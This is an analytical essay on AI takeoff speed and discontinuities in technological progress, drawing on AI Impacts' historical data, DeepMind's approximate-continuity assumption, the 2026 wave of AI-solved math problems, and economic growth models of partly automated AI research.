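The later study, which was much larger, covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to syphilis deaths. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred years. Most of the jumps came from messy data, so these totals contradict the first review less than they seem to. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and 14 were both robust and large. Ten events produced those 14, because one event can cause a jump on several measures.

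| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
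| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

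About a third of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in trends picked at random, because they went looking for discontinuities, took suggestions from the public and offered a bounty for good ones. Even in this hand-picked set, only 1.4 percent of new records were large, robust jumps. Grace came to think that jumps were more common than the first review had suggested, though still not that common.

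The jumps were also concentrated in one kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, and these trends had 73 of the 88 jumps. Measures closer to an activity's purpose had far fewer, and the three meant to capture overall value, including costs, had none. Three is a very small sample, and jumps in value are easy to miss because value is hard to measure. Still, the pattern suggests that a sudden leap on one AI benchmark is weak evidence of an equally sudden leap in AI's value to its users.

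A jump gives some evidence about later progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. When YBa₂Cu₃O₇ was discovered, for example, progress went from 0.4 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. If the pattern holds, further fast progress is more likely after a jump, and an observer should not assume that the trend will return to its old pace.

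### Approximate continuity

Sudden jumps in capability matter to AI developers because tests on one model would be weak evidence about the safety of a far more capable successor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan, which therefore rests partly on an assumption called *approximate continuity*. This is the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. It would let the company find flaws in its safety methods as models improve, and prepare for the next few steps instead of for arbitrarily powerful AI.

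The assumption does not limit how fast AI improves in calendar time. Suppose that every tenfold increase in inputs adds 10 points to a capability score, and that inputs normally grow tenfold every two years, so the score rises 5 points a year. If automated researchers then increase effective inputs a thousandfold in one year, the score rises 30 points. That is six years of normal progress in one year, or a five-year jump by AI Impacts' method, but it is exactly on trend when plotted against inputs. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump in calendar time once AI can do expert-level machine learning research, and regard this as consistent with their assumption. They expect to need AI help with safety work in that case, so that preparation speeds up too.

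The plan also tolerates some sudden gains relative to inputs, under three conditions. The gains must be small enough that a model does not go from completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. They must be rare enough for developers to handle each at reasonable expense. They must also be confined to narrow abilities, because a model that suddenly excels at one thing will probably still be held back by its other weaknesses on a complicated real-world job.

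The first of four claims supporting the assumption is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard on the same goal. Research splits into many smaller problems. If all of them need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to the same goal, the ups and downs in progress on each partly cancel out. Shah and colleagues support this claim with AI Impacts' historical search.

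The historical record is less reassuring than it looks, because a year of progress in a fast field is a large change. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. On that trend, a ten-year jump would be a training run a million times larger than expected. A jump could be far too small for AI Impacts to record and still be big enough to catch a safety team unprepared.

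They then turn to AI and claim that broad measures of capability have not shown large, sudden jumps. They cite Owen, who found that scores on two broad collections of tests were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. Gadre and colleagues made a more accurate prediction, estimating the average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point from models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Twenty points is a wide margin for judging whether a model can do something dangerous, but neither result suggests large breaks in the trend.

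The third claim concerns individual tasks, where sudden gains do occur. Shah and colleagues searched the literature and found only a few cases in which performance rose from no better than guessing to more than 90 percent in one step. They describe two of these cases, GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a test chosen to trip up language models. In both, the newer model was trained with roughly ten or more times as much computing power as the older one.

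Some apparent jumps come from how answers are scored. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about one time in a thousand. At 90 percent accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. As the model improves, its score for complete answers can therefore rise sharply while its score for individual digits rises gradually. Shah and colleagues concede that this is only partly comforting, since users usually want the complete answer, and researchers may think of the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

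Finally, Shah and colleagues judge that the specific ways people have proposed a future discontinuity might arise are unlikely to happen. AI Impacts had reached a similar view after reviewing eleven such arguments, which it found unconvincing but not decisively wrong. This is the weakest kind of support, because it covers only mechanisms someone has already thought of. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique could produce a discontinuous improvement, though they think it unlikely.

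### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

Mathematics is a good place to try the procedure, because open problems have long histories and it is usually clear when one has been resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved over time. Thirty-two were resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

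"More than" means that at most 31 problems were solved in those 34 years, or 0.91 a year. At that rate, solving 32 problems would take about 35 years. Subtracting the half-year that passed gives a jump of at least 34.6 years, which is well above AI Impacts' ten-year threshold and in its moderate class. The jump would be large only if ten or fewer of the problems had been solved between 1992 and 2025. It also looks robust, since half a year produced eight times as many solutions as the best previous full year.

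Counting famous problems solved by people as well as AI avoids starting the count at zero. If only AI solutions had been counted, the first one would have been an infinite relative increase, which is uninformative.

It is harder to say whether the 32 solutions are a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, because its definition refers to a particular advance and these results came in a series, from at least two companies and several systems. In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 6 October it released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of those were fully solved and another 27 percent were solved in special cases. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models.

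How much this matters depends on how often the analyst measures progress. Yearly measurements would show the whole wave as a single point far above the trend, while monthly ones could show several smaller jumps. At the past rate of 0.91 problems a year, a single release has to settle at least ten of the hundred problems on djbinder's list to be a ten-year jump. The October release may well have done so. It settled 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which language models ranked by importance. If it settled the same share of djbinder's list, that would be 18 problems, or about 20 years of past progress. The two lists rank problems in different ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

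Release dates can also exaggerate how sudden a change was. OpenAI could have found its October proofs over weeks and published them together. Similarly, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A trend drawn from those status changes would partly reflect delays in updating the website.

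A more basic difficulty is that the count changes only when a problem goes from unsolved to solved. Suppose every problem on the list requires an ability of between 80 and 90 on some scale, and the best AI improves by 5 points a year. At 75 and at 80 it solves none of them, at 85 it solves about half, and at 90 it solves them all. The count jumps even though ability has risen at a constant rate. So a real jump in solved problems does not show that mathematical ability jumped by 35 years, or that it jumped at all. There had been some warning that ability was rising, since AI systems won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in mid-2025.

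The count also depends on how many problems someone attempts. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems. The typical result used around three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Human mathematicians have never attempted 4,000 major problems in one season. Part of the jump therefore comes from the larger number of attempts, made possible by the low cost of each one.

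Counterexamples account for only a minority of the AI results, which makes the wave a stronger sign of general mathematical skill than if AI had merely solved the problems that yield to a clever counterexample. Among the top 300 problems in djbinder's analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In the October release they made up 21 percent. In August, two months before the 372 problems were released, Timothy Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models could find difficult proofs too. He doubted at the time that they were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that good and that fast would have produced much more of a flood of results.

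The choice of problems may exaggerate the jump. The longer a problem stays open, the more time papers have to mention it, so a ranking by mentions probably favours problems that had gone unsolved for decades. That would make the past rate of solutions look low and any later burst look large. After 32 solutions in six months, at most 68 of the hundred problems can be left, so the rate has to slow down soon even if AI keeps improving. Mathematicians can't simply add new problems to the list, either. Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are now being used up like a non-renewable resource. People can invent unlimited new problems, but solving most of them would teach mathematicians nothing.

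None of this refutes approximate continuity. Mathematics is only one field, although the October results covered most of it, and models from the same year still miscounted coffee mugs. The count is also plotted against calendar time, so it cannot show whether ability grew faster than the computing power and research effort that went into the models. The October model was also far from reliable, with full or partial results on about 9 percent of the problems it was given, down from a 45 percent success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The jump that would most worry Shah and colleagues is one from incapable to above 90 percent.

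The wave of mathematical results had barely affected economic measures. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some of their ideas would prove useful once people understood them. Christiano's definition of takeoff depends on world output, so it would have shown no change during the most productive six months in the history of mathematics.

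## How steady progress can cause a sudden change in what AI can do

The mathematical results of 2026 followed a couple of years of steadier improvement. High school mathematics still challenged AI systems in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI. By the end of 2025, they could solve problems thought to require top human experts. The next level of difficulty was problems that nobody had solved, and AI solved hundreds of them in a few months.

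There are several explanations of how gradual progress can have sudden results, and sceptics have a reply to each. AI that speeds up AI research is a different case because the underlying progress speeds up too.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task takes 500 steps and one mistake anywhere ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 0.66 percent chance (0.99^500) of completing the task. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9 percent, that chance rises to 61 percent (0.999^500). The improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the system useful to someone who needs the whole task done.

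Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for the longest task a system can complete at a given success rate:

Longest task in steps = ln(required success rate) / ln(accuracy per step)

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 99.9 percent, about 693. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

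The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the system never corrects a mistake. The researchers tested language models on a very easy task. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named words. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. When the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to include more errors, the model made more errors afterwards, and larger models were no less prone to this.

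Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete even four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Learning to correct mistakes could cause a jump by itself. If a system still errs on 1 percent of steps but starts to notice and repair nine out of ten errors, only 0.1 percent of steps end up wrong, and its success rate on the 500-step task rises from under 1 percent to 61 percent.

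One reply is that the jump disappears if you measure the length of tasks instead of success on one task. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' performance to estimate how long tasks would take people, and finds that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles about every six months. If the feasible number of steps grew at the same rate, the 500-step task would take about 20 months to go from under 1 percent to 61 percent. That is quick, but people tracking task length would see it coming, even if it surprised those who only checked now and then whether AI could do the task.

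Another reply is that people can check the work partway through. If they split the task into ten pieces of 50 steps, the 99 percent system gets each piece right 61 percent of the time. If a person checks every piece and has the system redo the bad ones, the system needs about 17 attempts to finish all ten. The system was therefore already useful under supervision, and the improvement mostly saves the supervisor's time. This reply fails when nobody can tell whether half-finished work is right.

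### A missing component

An AI system that lacks one essential part could be nearly complete and still not work, just as a car that is 99 percent complete can't run without a fuel pump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this "missing gears" and gives the example of an unfinished brain emulation.

Small language models provide a more literal example. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They looked at five model sizes, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. For much of training, a model gave the correct next item a tiny probability, which then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

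The leap came when the model learned certain *attention patterns*, which determine what earlier text it uses to predict the next item. To continue a repeated sequence, it needs both a pattern that attends to the previous item and one that copies what came next the last time. The researchers took the patterns from 16 of the model's attention units after the leap and put them into the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the ability, so nearly everything else the task required was already in place.

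This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the abilities were simple and the largest model had only 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sudden improvement also came at a different point in each run. A system that depends on thousands of such patterns might therefore improve quite smoothly overall, as it learns them one by one.

More generally, people usually have some other way to do the job. AI Impacts mentions the idea that half a word processor is not a useful step towards a whole one. But people already had typewriters, so the first complete word processor didn't take them from writing nothing to writing books.

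### Few remaining breakthroughs

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that all the breakthroughs still needed for HLMI are about the same size. If four remain, the last one covers a quarter of the remaining distance. If a hundred remain, the last one covers 1 percent, and AI just before the last breakthrough would be almost as useful as AI just after it.

The project based its definition of "few" on the history of AI, in which it tentatively counted three major paradigms and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It defined "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine new breakthroughs, and "a huge number" as more than ten new paradigms and a hundred new breakthroughs. For comparison, the computer scientist Stuart Russell named four breakthroughs that were still needed: understanding language or common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchy,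 and managing one's own thinking.

The case for a small number is that intelligence may be simple. AI Impacts lists three reasons people believe this: evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly, playing Go may require nearly all the mental moves needed for much other thinking, and deep learning may already be the right method. The last reason weakens the case for a jump, because if developers already have the right method, no final breakthrough remains to cause one, and progress depends on getting enough hardware.

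AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps. A more basic weakness is that nobody has settled what counts as one breakthrough. AI Impacts admits it has no definition, so counting breakthroughs gives little evidence of how likely a jump is.

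The argument may work better for a single field, which probably needs fewer breakthroughs than general intelligence does. Some people thought AlphaZero, a game-playing system, was a jump in how well one system could play several games. AI Impacts did not investigate the claim, and noted that it would matter only if people had previously worked toward that goal.

### Unused computing power

Designing and training an AI system usually takes far more computing power than running it. A developer who succeeds therefore has enough hardware to run many copies at once, or fewer copies at high speed. This does not by itself show that the total amount of machine intelligence will jump on the day the first human-level system is ready.

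AI Impacts replies that almost any software can spread this way. A better audio player can soon run on many machines, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse player.

Suppose a company owns a million chips. Its old system runs on all of them and does 90 units of work per chip each day. A new system that does 100 units per chip raises total output by 11 percent. Now suppose instead that the old system does only one unit per chip, and is so poor that it is worth running on just 1,000 chips. The new system is worth running on all million, so output rises by a factor of 100,000. This is a factor of 100 from better software multiplied by a factor of 1,000 from using the idle chips, which the company had no use for until the software improved.

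The October proofs came from thousands of cheap attempts and show how computing power can enlarge a change in ability. Because the cost of each result was modest, Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI had stopped using swarms of 10,000 agents.

One argument that extra hardware could cause a jump by itself is based on human evolution. Humans have larger brains than other hominids and are vastly more successful, so a somewhat larger AI might be disproportionately more capable. AI Impacts objects that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for the activities people are now good at. The comparison may therefore be poor evidence of what a smaller brain could do if it had been optimised for those activities. Also, if adding hardware were a cheap way to make large gains, developers would probably have done it already.

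### Uneven skills

A machine can't fully replace a person in a job until it is good enough at every skill the job requires. By then it may be far better than people at some of those skills. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for all conditions. Cycling could then suddenly become safer once these cars are common.

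Suppose that, on a scale where a human driver scores 1, a self-driving car scores 5 at spotting cyclists but 0.95 at understanding a police officer's hand signals, so regulators keep it off the road. The next year it scores 5.2 and 1.0, and regulators allow it. Neither skill has changed much, but the cars on the road are suddenly about five times as good at spotting cyclists as the drivers they replaced.

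AI Impacts points out that the same effect should cause a jump whenever one kind of process replaces another. Such replacements are common, but large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't cause a jump in navigation.

People can't benefit from some of an AI system's strengths while they still do part of the task themselves. For example, a computer's fast reactions are of little use in a car while a person is steering. Similarly, an office system that works a hundred times as fast as a person saves little time if someone has to approve each step, but a great deal once nobody does. Uneven skills are therefore more likely to lead to a sudden gain in speed than in knowledge, which people can get from an AI model by asking it.

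### Payoff thresholds and competition with people

Sometimes a technology improves gradually but its value rises suddenly. If an island is 50 miles away, increasing a boat's range from 49 to 51 miles makes it possible to reach the island.

AI Impacts replies that investment tends to smooth out such thresholds. In its example, guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and a gun that fired them at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. The buyer gets a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money hardly changes. AI Impacts says that the argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it.

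The reply only works if people foresee the gain, since nobody invests to reach a threshold they don't know about. It also concerns value for money, and the same investment makes the technical measure *more* abrupt, because the speed of guns jumps from 100 to 500. That matters for dangerous abilities, because a faster gun is more dangerous regardless of how much it cost.

A variant of the argument treats human ability as the threshold. If every worker charged $10 for a task, a machine that cost $11 would get no work, and one that cost $9 could get all of it. AI Impacts answers that people vary in skill, and that a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. If workers' prices were spread evenly between $5 and $50, cutting the machine's cost from $11 to $9 would win it only another 4 percent of the work.

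This answer is convincing for most jobs but not for research, where only new results count. In mathematics, the threshold is what all mathematicians together have proved so far. A machine slightly below it mostly proves known results, but a small improvement that takes it past the threshold can let it prove many new theorems. That helps to explain how AI went so quickly from being mocked for its multiplication, as djbinder recalls, to solving famous open problems.

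### The dispute over abrupt abilities in language models

Language models offer the most data on whether smooth progress has abrupt results. As developers add data and computing power, a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly and predictably. Individual abilities don't always improve this way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

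Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected some early examples in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80 percent of the time. On a programming test, a Google model's success rate rose from 6 to 13 percent when its size doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase. The researchers compared predicting a specific ability to predicting the weather on a particular day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season.

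Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can turn steady gains in the accuracy of each digit into a sharp rise in correct answers. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses.

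They also retested GPT-3 models on arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even when they gave credit only for fully correct answers, they found that the small models did better than chance once they tested them on more questions. A small test can miss this ability, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of a hundred.

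The paper showed that scoring can create a jump, but not that all jumps arise that way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the earlier paper's test for emergence, which divides the total gain by a typical gain between one model size and the next. If four models of increasing size score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the total gain is 85 points and the median gain between sizes is 10. The result, 8.5, falls below the test's threshold, although most people would call the last gain a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tried scores that give partial credit on two multiple-choice exams, and performance still turned upwards once the model's loss fell below a certain level.

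### Predicting abilities: studies from 2025 and 2026

Average performance is much easier to predict than individual abilities. Gadre and colleagues had predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one point. Using the same project's data, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined 46 tasks one at a time in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Performance on some of the other 28 jumped, but on others it was noisy, got worse or showed no trend. Performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in one project's data but followed a clean trend in another's.

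Luck explains some of the irregularity. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, from hundreds of random starting points, and then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. Above a certain minimum size, the share that succeeded grew gradually as the models got larger.

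A developer who trains only one model of each size would not see that gradual change. If the chance of success at five sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, a typical result is three failures followed by two successes, which looks like a threshold. Scoring can't fully explain the split between the two groups of models, because they remained distinct under a continuous measure. In a similar experiment on a multiple-choice exam, though, one group scored near zero because its models had not learned to answer with A, B, C or D, so an apparent leap in knowledge can partly be the result of learning the answer format.

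*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when they have equal loss, even if they differ in size and design. A developer can use this finding to predict that two models will match, but not to predict which abilities the next reduction in loss will bring.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside the model for an early warning. The ability was again continuing a repeated sequence, and the warning sign was the pattern of attention to the previous item. In 30 small models, this pattern typically formed 975 training steps, or about 15 percent of training, before the ability appeared. An alarm based on loss gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, where it gave the right range in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the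 other.

The warning sign could also mislead. In an artificial language where the early pattern was useful in its own right, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop. Adding a second signal removed the false alarms. But the method requires knowing which ability to look for and how it works inside the model, which is hard to know for something like legal reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still warns that tests partway through training offer limited assurance about the finished model.

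Forecasts for larger models have been fairly accurate except in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of training computation. Estimates from earlier models predicted the limit for later ones with an error below 2 percent on four of six tests, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested predictions about half a year ahead, and a method based on comparing models in pairs underestimated the mathematical ability of early 2025 reasoning models. Both forecasts were probably too low because developers had found ways to improve mathematical reasoning other than a larger initial training run.

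### Which causes need human-level AI

All of these causes can operate before human-level AI exists. Three of them have versions that concern its arrival: a final breakthrough that completes general intelligence, a system that becomes good enough to replace people at everything, and a machine that overtakes human workers across the whole economy. But chained steps, missing components and payoff thresholds can also cause smaller jumps in a single field, job or task from the outset, and spare computing power can enlarge a jump at any level of ability.

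Ability in a narrow field is more prone to jumps than general ability because it depends on fewer skills. Suppose general ability is the average score on 100 skills. If one skill jumps from 0 to 100, the average rises by one point. In a field that depends on four skills, the same jump raises the average by 25 points. If the work requires all four skills and the other three are already good enough, a system that could not do the work at all can now do it.

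Improved reliability could change many fields at once, since almost any long task becomes easier when a system makes fewer mistakes per step. This would not require human-level ability. A system could become reliable enough for 500-step tasks in programming, accounting and chemistry and still be unable to learn a new job or count the mugs in a picture.

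## How partly automated AI research can speed itself up

When AI gets better at AI research, it helps to produce better AI, which can then do more of the research. AI Impacts notes that people usually imagine this loop starting once AI is human-level at some tasks, such as AI development, which may happen well before anyone recognises AI as human-level in general.

AI Impacts replies that a feedback loop is weak evidence for sudden gains, because positive feedback is common and very rarely becomes fast and persistent enough to dominate events. The group wrote that the argument could be strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Economists have since built several such models, with results that range from a temporary spurt to runaway acceleration, depending on the assumptions.

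### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research advances technology:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which technology improves. The symbols on the right are:

- A is the level of AI technology, for example how much useful work software gets out of a given amount of computing power.
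- R is research effort.
- λ (between 0 and 1) measures how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work.
- β (above 0) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.
- δ is a constant that makes the units match.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate in proportional terms:

Growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

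If research effort stays the same, growth slows as technology advances. When β is 0.8, for example, doubling A cuts growth from 10 percent a year to 5.7 percent.

Shah and colleagues work through the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then does twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling of A makes growth 15 percent faster. If β is instead 1.25, each doubling makes growth 16 percent slower, even though AI does all the research. Progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed, is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

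The evidence on this ratio is inconclusive. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, whose best data were for computer chess. They estimated the ratio there at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for computer vision and several other kinds of software were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that automating AI research is enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. But the feedback loop doesn't require full automation. It operates whenever better AI adds to research effort, and its strength depends on how much AI adds.

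### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a much better one.

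Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do a share α of these tasks, which is its *capability*, and people have to do the rest. *Efficiency*, ν, is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips that run AI researchers, Z, stay fixed. Multiplying ν by Z gives the supply of AI labour, X, in human-researcher equivalents. X is effective compute for running AI, and the model leaves out the computing power used to train it.

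A substitution parameter σ, between 0 and 1, describes how far plenty of work on one task makes up for too little on another. At 0 it doesn't help at all, and the scarcest task sets the pace. Assuming that managers allocate people and chips as well as possible, total research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This formula applies when α is at most X / (L + X). Above that, AI labour is spread so thinly that people also work on the tasks AI can do, and R equals L + X.

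Suppose AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If there is as much AI labour as human labour, research effort doubles. Ten times as much AI labour as human labour raises effort to 4.3 times the human-only level, and a hundred times as much raises it to 5.5 times. The gains shrink because people still have to do the other half of the work. Even with unlimited AI labour, effort cannot exceed a cap:

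Maximum research effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the cap is about 6 times the human baseline when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. The cap rises steeply because people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of work on the rest.

The cap is very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from a model of economy-wide automation and treated anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. The table gives the cap, as a multiple of the human baseline, for σ values of 0, 0.61 and 0.83.

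| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75% | 4 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 760,000 |

To sustain an explosion, AI must therefore both become more efficient and learn new tasks. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to another 1,000, AI that learns every task without becoming more efficient can at most double research effort, because the same chips are spread across more tasks.

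To turn this into a loop, Tadepalli assumes that both capability and efficiency improve with the level of technology:

Share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)

Efficiency = c × A^η

Here c is a constant, while μ and η measure how strongly each quantity responds to better technology. If μ is 0.5, a fourfold rise in A from its starting value of 1 leaves people with half the tasks, and a hundredfold rise leaves them with a tenth. A software intelligence explosion then requires both of these conditions:

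- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition requires the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The capability condition requires the cap that human work imposes to rise fast enough to do the same. For example, if λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.61, η has to be above 1 and μ above 0.39. A surplus on one condition can't make up for a shortfall on the other.

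Neither condition requires full automation. In this model the share of tasks left to people never reaches zero, but it has to keep shrinking. Suppose λ and β are both 1, σ is 0.61, and AI never automates more than 90 percent of tasks. Research effort can then rise at most 370-fold, so growth must fall back to its original rate by the time technology has improved 370-fold. That would not be an explosion by Tadepalli's definition, but it could still be an enormous change in a short time.

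### Checking the conditions against data

The level of technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ or η directly. Tadepalli shows that each condition is equivalent to a ratio of recent growth rates being above 1.

For efficiency, the ratio is the growth of AI's efficiency at a fixed task divided by the growth of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely enough for an explosion.

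Capability is harder to measure, because no public list records which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli relies on the *time horizon*, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, and uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Better software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. Tadepalli calculates capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

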